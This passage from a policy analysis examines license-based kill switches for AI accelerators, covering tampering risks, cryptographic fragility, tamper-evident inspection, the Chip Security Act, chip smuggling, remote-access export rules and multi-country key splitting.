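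Physical tampering is slower, but current accelerators have little protection against it. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie's blocks would make an attacker repeat the work thousands of times per chip, and each block could include a detector that cancels the usage allowance when it senses interference. Petrie says the most common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the smallest features on modern AI chips. Ansari thinks specialized state laboratories could still edit such circuits, but only on a small number of chips.

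An owner might also tamper with the meter so that it recorded less work than the chip had done. Petrie suggests comparing the chip's clocks, as in the firmware design, and putting several counters inside each security block. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring electricity use as an independent check, because a false reading would require physical changes to the equipment.

States could also weaken the lock before the chip leaves the factory. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than laboratory attacks because a hidden design flaw would reach an entire production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. This could catch a factory that altered some of the chips, but it would help less against a subtle weakness in the approved design, since every chip would match that design. *Verifiable Semiconductor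 Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

Rival blocs could each supply part of the lock. In *Part III* of their work on flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a chip that has two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and shuts down if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie consider this design affordable even if it raised the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

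### How earlier locks held up

An obvious comparison for a lock on AI chips is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which also restricted how owners could use the company's chips. In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers that ran at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit depended on the chip, the card's start-up firmware and the driver together, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia had assured buyers that a secure exchange between the three would prevent anyone from removing the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

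Nvidia's mining limit on the RTX 3060 lasted about three weeks. PCGamesN's *Nvidia admits it accidentally unlocked the RTX 3060 for crypto miners* (2021) reports that Nvidia had removed the limit in a test version of its driver. Nvidia said the driver contained code for internal development and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating online. XDA Developers mentions reports from a week earlier that outsiders had removed the limit, but only Nvidia's own removal was confirmed.

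A data center lock would have the advantages of leaving the driver out of the decision and not having to recognize what the chip was computing. But the same kind of mistake could defeat it. Engineers need firmware without the lock for testing, and if the vendor signed one such file with its normal key and it got out, every chip whose rollback counter allowed that version would run it. Withdrawing the file would be as ineffective as it was in 2021.

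Intel's SGX is a closer match in one respect, because it has to withstand whoever controls the computer. It creates a protected area in the processor where a program can run without the rest of the computer reading its data. Ansari lists a series of attacks on it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, as a warning that such protection is hard to get right. But SGX is harder to secure than a kill switch. It fails if an attacker extracts one important secret from one processor, whereas an owner who wants to train a large model has to unlock thousands of chips.

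Apple has done better with the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that has largely withstood attack in recent years. Rohlf takes this example from CNAS's report. An iPhone, like an accelerator, stays in its owner's possession, but Rohlf expects adversaries to invest far more in breaking an export lock than anyone has spent on unlocking phones.

The strongest commercial examples are small sealed devices that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. These devices resemble the sealed enclosure in flexHEG, but they don't have to get rid of an accelerator's heat. It is also unclear how well they would resist an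 attack by a state.

Four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that a lock is safer in a small, separate piece of hardware built for security than spread across a driver and a general-purpose processor. A lock added to the H100 by firmware update would fall in between, because it would run on the chip's own controllers but share them with much other code.

### Cryptography that nobody can replace

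Someone who learned to forge signatures could defeat every version of the lock that relies on them, without a laboratory or a stolen key.

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of their unreleased AI models had separately turned up flaws in certain cryptographic systems that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they have been there since the systems were designed. The companies named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rest on different mathematics and are also meant to withstand quantum computers. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

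Petrie's main security block uses elliptic-curve signatures, a common type that predates the post-quantum standards. The announcement is a reason to be careful about making any method permanent, but it isn't evidence that the design is broken, because neither company has said whether its findings affect these signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, mostly by changing software. A signature check built into a chip's wiring can't be changed that way. Ansari notes that if such a method becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

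The designer of a wired-in check therefore has to trust one method for the whole life of the chip. Designing a lock and replacing older chips takes years, so a method chosen in 2027 might have to last well into the 2030s.

Only part of a firmware lock is easier to fix. The vendor could send out new firmware that checks licenses by a different method, but secure boot begins with a program that nobody can rewrite. If that program relied on a broken signature method, an owner could forge the vendor's approval and install firmware with no lock. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to use post-quantum signatures, and mention that the company zeroRISC has worked on a secure boot process that uses them.

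Petrie's mix of block designs, some of which could use post-quantum signatures, would keep a chip locked if only one method failed. But some blocks share secrets with the authority, which has to store a copy of every secret. Anyone who stole that database could unlock those blocks on every chip in it, but would still need to defeat the signature blocks separately, so the mixture is safer than either kind alone.

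December's announcement gives a designer starting now good reason to make a post-quantum standard the main method. Petrie was wary of relying on one in 2025 because experts were still reviewing the algorithms, and one wired into the chip would be as permanent as an elliptic-curve algorithm. So there is still a case for mixing methods.

### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that a lock for treaties can be breakable as long as breaking it leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, much as international nuclear inspectors use seals and material records to catch cheating. CNAS also thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and that they would be easier to build than tamper-proof ones.

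The reasoning comes from a standard model in cryptography. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains it, cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught is greater than the expected gain. The chance of detection depends on how many chips the owner has to tamper with, and large training runs need a lot of them. Suppose inspectors check randomly chosen chips in a cluster of 100,000, and tampering always leaves a mark:

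| Chips tampered with | Chance of finding at least one by checking 50 | By checking 300 | Time for the unlocked chips to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 26% | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 39% | 95% | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | Nearly 100% | 29 days |

An owner who tampers with few enough chips to escape notice gets little computing power from them. This largely holds even if the seals are imperfect. If tampering left a visible mark only half the time, checking 50 chips would still have about a 92 percent chance of exposing an owner who had unlocked 10,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but doubt that anyone could defeat seals across a large part of a data center without being noticed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding guards and access controls so that seals and signing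 keys are never the only defense.

The argument depends, among other things, on how soon inspectors would discover that chips had been unlocked. With 10,000 unlocked chips, an owner could exceed 10^25 operations in a month. Inspectors who visited once a year could discover this up to 11 months too late, although the penalty might still deter the owner. Cameras or unannounced visits would shorten the delay.

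Seals also reveal only physical attacks. An owner could exploit a firmware flaw or forge licenses without opening the enclosure, so inspectors would find every seal intact. They would need other evidence, such as a data center using more electricity than its licensed use would require.

Inspection also fails if the owner stops hiding its tampering. A government that leaves a treaty can expel the inspectors and attack its chips openly, as often as it likes. Evidence of tampering would add little to what everyone already knew, so the lock would have to physically withstand the attacks, or at least hold long enough for other countries to respond.

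Inspectors cannot reach smuggled chips. Aarne and Petrie list diverting chips to a secret data center as one of the main ways to defeat flexHEG, alongside tampering at a known site and compromising the factory. An inspector who visits the original site can at most discover that the chips are missing, so the lock itself has to withstand the new owner. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

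## Which chips the control would reach

Even an unbreakable kill switch would stop only the chips that contain it, and no US law requires one. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would help the government find exported chips but would not stop them from running.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would originally have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Within a year, Commerce would also have had to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then require any it judged appropriate. This version could have led to a compulsory kill switch, since a kill switch modifies a chip's functionality.

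Lawmakers soon ruled that out. A July 2025 redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), added a clause on kill switches that is also in the 2026 amendment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, gives the vote as 42-0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, so the committee may have recorded individual votes later that day.

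In June, Huizenga offered a new version as an addition to the annual defense bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs from the original in several ways:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement for exported chips | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion |
| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year |
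| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Required | Not mentioned |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require one |

The June version might not require exporters to change the chips at all. Periodic audits of the data center could be enough, as could periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

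The June text neither orders nor forbids a kill switch. It says that nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would confine a chip to a permitted area). This limits only what the bill compels Commerce to do, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers under export law. The provisions on later enhancements might also give Commerce some room. They require it to assess any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and then allow it to require the mechanisms it finds suitable. But the bill never expressly authorizes Commerce to disable a chip, and a vendor that sued could argue that Congress mentioned kill switches only to show that it didn't want them.

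FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urges a yes vote, says the March version ensures that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June wording is weaker because it doesn't stop Commerce from acting on its own initiative.

The amendment applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, and it expressly excludes chips in the United States. It also excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards. A developer training a model in Texas would be unaffected, so it does little to support using a kill switch to enforce domestic permits.

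The bill is now close to passing. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the final defense package. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the bill had changed little. The final text was not yet public, so the kill-switch clause could still differ from the June version. Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed an annual defense bill for half a century.

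If the bill became law at the end of December with the June deadlines, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027 and publish a final rule by the end of that year. The first assessment of enhancements would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two years to require any of them. Even if Commerce decided the law allowed a kill switch, it might not require one until the end of 2030.

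### What a location check can establish

One way to comply with the act is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's reply. The chip signs the server's nonce (a number used only once) with its own secret key, so an owner cannot have another computer near the server answer for a chip that has left the country.

Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond. If the signed reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within about 1.5 kilometers of the server. Any delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. If the chip took a millisecond to produce its signature and the server did not allow for that, the limit would grow by 150 kilometers. Owners can add delays too, but they can't make a distant chip look close.

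Over ordinary networks, the check is less precise, with an accuracy of about 50 miles according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify a building. The group adds that a software update could provide the check without changing the hardware. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that this was also the cheapest of the act's options.

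If a location check finds a chip in the wrong country, the authorities have evidence against whoever exported it, but the chip keeps working for its new owner. If the chip stops responding, it may be in China, broken, or disconnected. The June amendment lets Commerce require companies to report failed checks after a reasonable time for repairs. An investigation would follow, and by then a smuggler could have used the chip for months.

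### Foster's plan to license operation

Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further. In 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill to track chips and keep them from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the license before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

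This is the first of these proposals since the original Senate bill that could put a kill switch into American law, but Foster hasn't published a text. Its reach would depend largely on what "connect" means. If a chip had to check its license before connecting to its host, an unlicensed chip couldn't do any work. An owner could avoid the check by running the cluster offline if it were required only before joining an outside network. Foster's earlier idea of time-limited licenses that the chip checks when it boots suggests the stricter meaning.

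It is also unclear whether the bill would cover chips in the United States. A requirement for all advanced GPUs would affect American developers, but one tied to export controls would not. Foster's chances of passing the bill may improve in January, when his party takes control of the House.

### Chips already sold

A new law could require vendors to build the lock into future chips. Adding it to chips already in data centers requires a firmware update and the cooperation of the owner, who gets nothing in return. Both CNAS and Petrie thought firmware updates could add an early version to exported chips, within the limits of the chips' spare memory.

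The best way to persuade owners to install the locked firmware may be to make future purchases depend on it. If an operator with 10,000 unlocked chips wanted to buy 25,000 newer ones, Nvidia or Commerce could refuse the sale until every old chip sent an attestation report showing the locked firmware and a raised rollback counter. An operator that needs new chips to keep up with its competitors would probably agree, but one content with its existing chips could refuse. Nvidia has recently shown that it can impose such conditions by requiring foreign neoclouds to adopt its tracking software.

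Because the H100's main firmware comes with the driver, Nvidia could also put the lock in a driver release that owners want, such as one that fixes a serious security flaw or supports a new feature. Many owners would install it. Others would stay on the old release and leave the flaw unfixed, and some might come to distrust security updates in general.

The June amendment could lead to rewards for countries that update installed chips. Commerce would have to report on whether to loosen export rules for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. If a country could import more chips by updating its old ones, its government would have a reason to press local operators to update them. The legal requirement itself mostly doesn't cover installed chips. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a resale in Malaysia could trigger it, but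 it wouldn't affect a chip that stayed with the same owner for the same use.

None of this works on buyers of smuggled chips, who don't purchase from Nvidia and can use the chips without its updates. Retrofitting is therefore much more promising for regulating known companies than for stopping smuggling.

### How quickly locked chips would become the majority

If owners of old chips don't install the lock, its reach depends on how fast new chips outnumber them. Suppose that from some start date every new accelerator in the world has a lock, and nobody retires an old one. If total computing capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

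share of capacity with a lock = 1 − 1/*g*^*t*

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. If every new chip had a lock, 60 percent of capacity (1 − 1/2.5) would have one after one year, and 84 percent after two years.

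Another Epoch AI estimate, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), counts all the chips sold to date. But it measures their capacity to run AI agents, which has grown faster largely because of newer chips, so it is probably too high for training. The table uses it as a fast case and adds a slow one in which growth falls to 1.5-fold:

| Time since the start date | 1.5-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth | 4.6-fold growth |
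|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 60% | 78% |
| 2 years | 56% | 84% | 95% |
| 3 years | 70% | 94% | 99% |

These percentages are encouraging if the aim is to keep anyone from competing with the most advanced developers. After total capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year for three years, all unlocked chips combined would make up only 6 percent of it.

The control would be less useful for keeping everyone below a fixed limit, because older chips without the lock would keep running. A cluster of 100,000 H100s from before the start date could still perform 10^25 operations in about three days, however many locked chips existed elsewhere. Wear and breakdowns would reduce the old stock over time, but owners could slow this by using some chips for spare parts.

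Every year of delay also adds to the unlocked stock. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and locked chips don't go on sale until the end of 2030, the world will have about 39 times as much unlocked capacity by then as it does today (2.5^4). Even at 1.5-fold growth, it will have about five times as much. A weak firmware lock that ships early could therefore reach more computing power than a strong silicon lock that takes years to develop, at least for the first few years.

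The calculation assumes that every new chip has a lock. If the requirement covered only exports, and exports made up a third of new capacity, the share after two years would be 28 percent instead of 84 percent. An export rule would not cover, for example, chips that Google designs and uses in its own American data centers.

### Chinese-made and smuggled chips

American law can't put a firmware lock in a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese vendor, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C AI chips in 2026. If Huawei met that target, a sixth of the output would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The chips would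 be slower than Nvidia's best, but they wouldn't depend on an American license.

Chinese production could also weaken the American rules. Under the June amendment, Commerce must assess each year how competitive foreign chips are. It can waive the security requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers haven't dealt with the large numbers of foreign chips outside the rules. If buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia began choosing Huawei to avoid American locks, vendors could cite this as grounds for a waiver.

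China could require its own vendors to install locks, and it might do so under an international agreement, but not if an American authority issued the licenses.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. CNAS estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. The two claims are compatible because Nvidia was describing known cases and CNAS was estimating the total.

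The number of chips one owner controls matters more than the total. If the median estimate is right and the chips were about as fast as H100s, one in 14 of them would make a cluster of 10,000, which could perform 10^25 operations in a month.

A lock helps only if it is in the chip before smugglers get the chip. Chips smuggled without one will run until they wear out. Once locked chips went on sale, smugglers would also have good reason to look for older ones, so the black-market price of unlocked chips would probably rise.

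Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Authorities could use these records to notice missing chips sooner, by checking whether a data center has fewer chips than it imported or uses too little electricity for the number it claims to have.

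### Training across many sites

Each chip with a built-in lock needs its own license, however many other chips share its building, so splitting a training run between data centers doesn't get around the lock. Splitting does let a developer combine small groups of unlocked chips that would each be easy to overlook.

Suppose a developer finds ten sites with 1,000 unlocked chips each. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, the 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. If slow links between the sites doubled the length of each training step, the job would take about 58 days. That delay would be inconvenient, but it would hardly stop a developer who had already worked to avoid the lock.

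If the sites had different kinds of chips, the developer would also have to divide the work according to each group's speed, so that fast chips didn't wait for slow ones. Nvidia and Huawei chips also need different software. These problems limit how well a developer could pool leftover H100s with Chinese accelerators, but a pool of similar Nvidia chips would avoid most of them.

### Rented capacity abroad

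A Chinese company doesn't have to smuggle chips if it can rent them. It can send its code and data over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. A location check won't catch this, because every chip is where it should be. A simple operating license won't stop it either, because the chips belong to a lawful owner and the lock can't identify who is sending them work.

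The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule BIS released in November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice.

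The new rule, which took effect on November 19, requires an export license for advanced chips if the seller knows they are going to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of peak computing power. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says this is equal to about 750 H100s.

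If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 750 chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the threshold is low enough to catch most large training runs. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share resources or workloads, to keep customers from avoiding the threshold by dividing their work. Sites that shared a training run would probably count as linked if someone noticed the connection.

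The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data center that bought its chips for local customers and later began renting a large share of them to a Chinese company would need authorization for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already providing such access have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores, can qualify for an exemption.

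In effect, this makes permission to use a chip depend on how its owner uses it after the sale, much as an operating license would, but nothing in the chip enforces it. Data centers that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those restrictions could limit their supply of new chips but would not stop the chips they already have from running.

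BIS relies heavily on sellers to find out who the customers are. It expects an exporter to keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. A Chinese company could still hide behind an intermediary, since the rule covers indirect access only if the exporter knows about it.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly give Commerce authority over rented computing power. WilmerHale infers from this that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. Congress hasn't passed that bill. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have also cleared for the defense package, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

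The rule also covers direct sales to several likely transit countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. BIS could try to make locked firmware a condition of these licenses, but it hasn't announced a plan to do so.

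A lock would let the authorities act against chips already abroad, because they could refuse to renew the operating licenses of a data center that broke the rule. But they would find it hard to stop only the forbidden customer. Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips and rents 5,000 of them to a Chinese company without permission. If the authorities refused licenses for those 5,000, the operator could move the company's work to the other 15,000 and turn away some lawful customers instead. To be sure of stopping the work, the authorities would have to refuse licenses for nearly all the chips, including those that serve local hospitals and banks.

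## Who holds the keys, and what a wrong shutdown would cost

The authority's license key lets its holder cut off a data center, along with the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Anyone who has the vendor's firmware key can remove the lock altogether.

### Why the vendor's key is stronger

Suppose an operator's licenses are about to run out and the authority won't renew them. If the vendor takes the operator's side, it can sign and send new firmware that omits the license check. Secure boot and the rollback counter would accept the new version, and the chip would never need another license.

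The vendor could also keep the check but make itself the licensing authority by replacing the authority's public key in the firmware with its own.

The vendor has less power to shut chips down than to unlock them, because the owner has to install the new firmware in either case. An owner who wants to escape the lock will do so gladly, but a wary owner could decline firmware that would disable the chips.

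Governments could also use the vendor's firmware-signing key to get around licensing. Suppose the United States and five other countries share control of licensing, and the group refuses licenses to an American government project. Washington could press Nvidia to sign unlocked firmware for the project, and the other five countries couldn't stop those chips. Sharing the license key therefore does little to constrain the vendor's home country unless something also limits the use of the firmware key.

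### Limiting the vendor's power

One limit is an outside audit of the lock, which Petrie wants done by auditors and researchers with no ties to chipmakers because vendors may put low costs and undisturbed customers first. The auditors would also have to check every later release and confirm that each file matches the source code they read. They could still miss a special version that the vendor signed for one customer and never published. An attestation report would reveal the unfamiliar firmware, but an owner who no longer needs licenses has no reason to send one.

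Another option is joint signing. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a governing body to oversee the authorization of firmware updates, so that no update weakens the lock. A new chip could require signatures from both the vendor and that body. Existing chips accept only the vendor's signature, but the vendor could in principle split its private key with the outside body, so that both were needed to produce that signature. However, the vendor has had the whole key for years and can't prove that it has destroyed every copy. Joint signing would also delay urgent security fixes whenever the two parties disagreed.

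The strongest limit is to build the authority's public key into the hardware, as in Petrie's security blocks, which new firmware can't unlock. Petrie prefers to wire the key in rather than have the factory store it later in memory that can be written only once, since somebody could put the wrong key there by accident or on purpose.

But a wired-in key makes mistakes permanent. If a thief copies the authority's private key, the authority can't move existing chips to a new one. If the authority loses the key, nobody can ever license those chips again. Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups in several places to guard against loss, though every backup is another target for thieves.

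### Splitting the license key

Foster proposes dividing control of licensing among six countries, any four of which could issue a license. The system would then keep working if one government became untrustworthy or disappeared, as Foster says Taiwan's might in a military attack.

The mathematics for splitting a key is simple. A private key is a large number, *k*. Choose three other numbers at random and form the curve

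*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³

Each country receives one point on the curve, and none receives the point at *x* = 0, where the curve's value is *k*. Four points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key. With only three points, every possible value of *k* remains equally likely. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps the arithmetic exact.)

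However, the computer that combines four countries' points could keep the whole key. It would be safer for each country to have its own key and sign the license separately. The chip would store six public keys and accept a license only if it had four valid signatures.

Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when a license is due, and that these chances are independent. Licensing fails if three or more countries don't sign. There are 20 ways to choose three countries out of six, 15 ways to choose four and 6 ways to choose five, so the chance of failure is

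20 × 0.1³ × 0.9³ + 15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percent

Now suppose thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing each key. They need four keys to forge a license, so only the last three terms count, and the chance is about 0.13 percent. With a single key holder, both risks would be 10 percent. The table shows how they change with the number of signatures required:

| Signatures required | Chance that licensing fails | Chance that thieves can forge licenses | Countries needed to block a license |
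|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.006% | 11% | 5 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.13% | 1.6% | 4 |
| 4 of 6 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 3 |
| 5 of 6 | 11% | 0.006% | 2 |
| 6 of 6 | 47% | 0.0001% | 1 |

Requiring four signatures favors security over reliability. With weekly renewals, a 1.6 percent failure rate means nearly one failed renewal a year, so chips would need some licenses in reserve. The requirement also makes coercion harder, because Washington would have to persuade two other countries before it could cut off a buyer. But it would slow an emergency shutdown, since a country that discovered a danger couldn't stop the licenses on its own.

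The figures depend on the six countries acting independently, which is doubtful. Foster's key holders would be countries that control critical steps in chip production, and he mentions the Netherlands, France, Germany, South Korea and Japan, all of which have close security or trade ties to the United States. The Match Act, another bill before Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Standard. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that lawmakers have cleared the bill for the final defense package. A government that yields to US pressure over equipment might also yield over licenses.

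Even a 5 percent chance that American pressure makes three allies refuse together would raise the chance of failure from 1.6 percent to about 6.5 percent. Key thefts can be linked as well. If all six countries kept their keys in the same model of signing device, and there were a 2 percent chance that a flaw in it exposed every key, the risk of forgery would rise from 0.13 percent to about 2.1 percent. The countries could reduce that risk by buying devices from different makers, but diversifying their alliances would be harder.

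If Taiwan's key were permanently lost, licensing would need four signatures from the remaining five countries, and the chance of failure would rise to about 8 percent. The countries would want to replace Taiwan quickly, but they couldn't do that on chips with all six public keys wired in.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is the fullest public argument against this kind of lock. Nvidia has commercial reasons to oppose kill switches, but its objections deserve answers on their merits.

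Nvidia calls kill switches a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who exploited one could make all American-made chips useless. The danger is serious if chips obey an "off" command, because anyone who can forge the command can stop them. A dead-man's switch has no such command, so someone who steals the license key can keep chips running but can't turn them off.

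An attacker who wanted to stop the chips would have to keep licenses from reaching them, perhaps by destroying the keys or taking the authority's servers offline. Backup delivery routes, such as the satellite links Petrie suggests, would keep chips running without weakening the lock. Longer licenses would also help, but they would give violators more time before their chips stop.

The risk of a software flaw is harder to dismiss, because the lock adds code that can stop the chip. An intruder who found a bug in that code might be able to erase the chip's allowance. Outside testing could reduce this risk but not remove it. Someone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could already sign an update that disabled the company's chips, so a kill switch would add a second way to cause the same harm.

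Nvidia compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have held keys that let it decrypt users' communications. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major design flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says only one commercial phone ever contained the chip.

The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that the flaw let users shut the government out. The center wrongly describes it as giving outsiders access through the backdoor. Each message carried a data field that let the government recover its key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected the field against forgery. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then communicate with encryption that the government couldn't unlock. The closest lesson for a chip lock is that the chip's owner may find a way around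 it.

Clipper also differs from a license lock because the government's keys could expose private conversations, while a license key reveals nothing about the work on a chip. But Clipper is good evidence for Nvidia's point about trust, because customers largely refused to buy a product with government access built in.

Nvidia also objects that owners wouldn't control the switch. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects the comparison with "find my phone" features because phone owners can choose whether to use them. Nvidia is right about that difference, since a lock that the owner could turn off would be useless. But much of Nvidia's statement is about secret backdoors, and a license lock need not be secret. An open design like the one Petrie and colleagues want would answer the accusation of spying, though buyers would still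 depend on someone else's permission.

### Hospitals and the price of a mistake

Nvidia says its GPUs are in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Few proposals would reach the chips inside such machines, because most target data center chips. A hospital that rents data center chips to analyze its scans would be more exposed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns of a risk to human life if systems like these cannot shut down safely or switch to a backup.

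An authority could protect hospitals by exempting some chips, but any exempt chip could also be used for training. Exempting 1 percent of a million chips would leave 10,000 unlocked, enough for a single owner to perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

Throttling is no better as a compromise. A chip running at 1 percent of normal speed would be almost useless to a hospital. Half speed might keep essential services going, but it would also let a developer keep training at that speed. The safest option for the hospital is a second supplier with separately licensed chips, which costs money but doesn't weaken the kill switch.

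For an ordinary business, the damage is mostly financial. At $40,000 per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion, or about $2.2 million for each day of a five-year working life. A wrongful one-week shutdown would waste about $15 million of chip time, not counting the building, the staff or lost customers. If one authority made the same mistake with ten million chips, it would waste about $1.5 billion. Permanently losing the license key would cost far more, because every chip that depended on it would become useless.

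In June 2026 the US government showed how abruptly it could cut off an AI service, acting through a company rather than through chips. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 required the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

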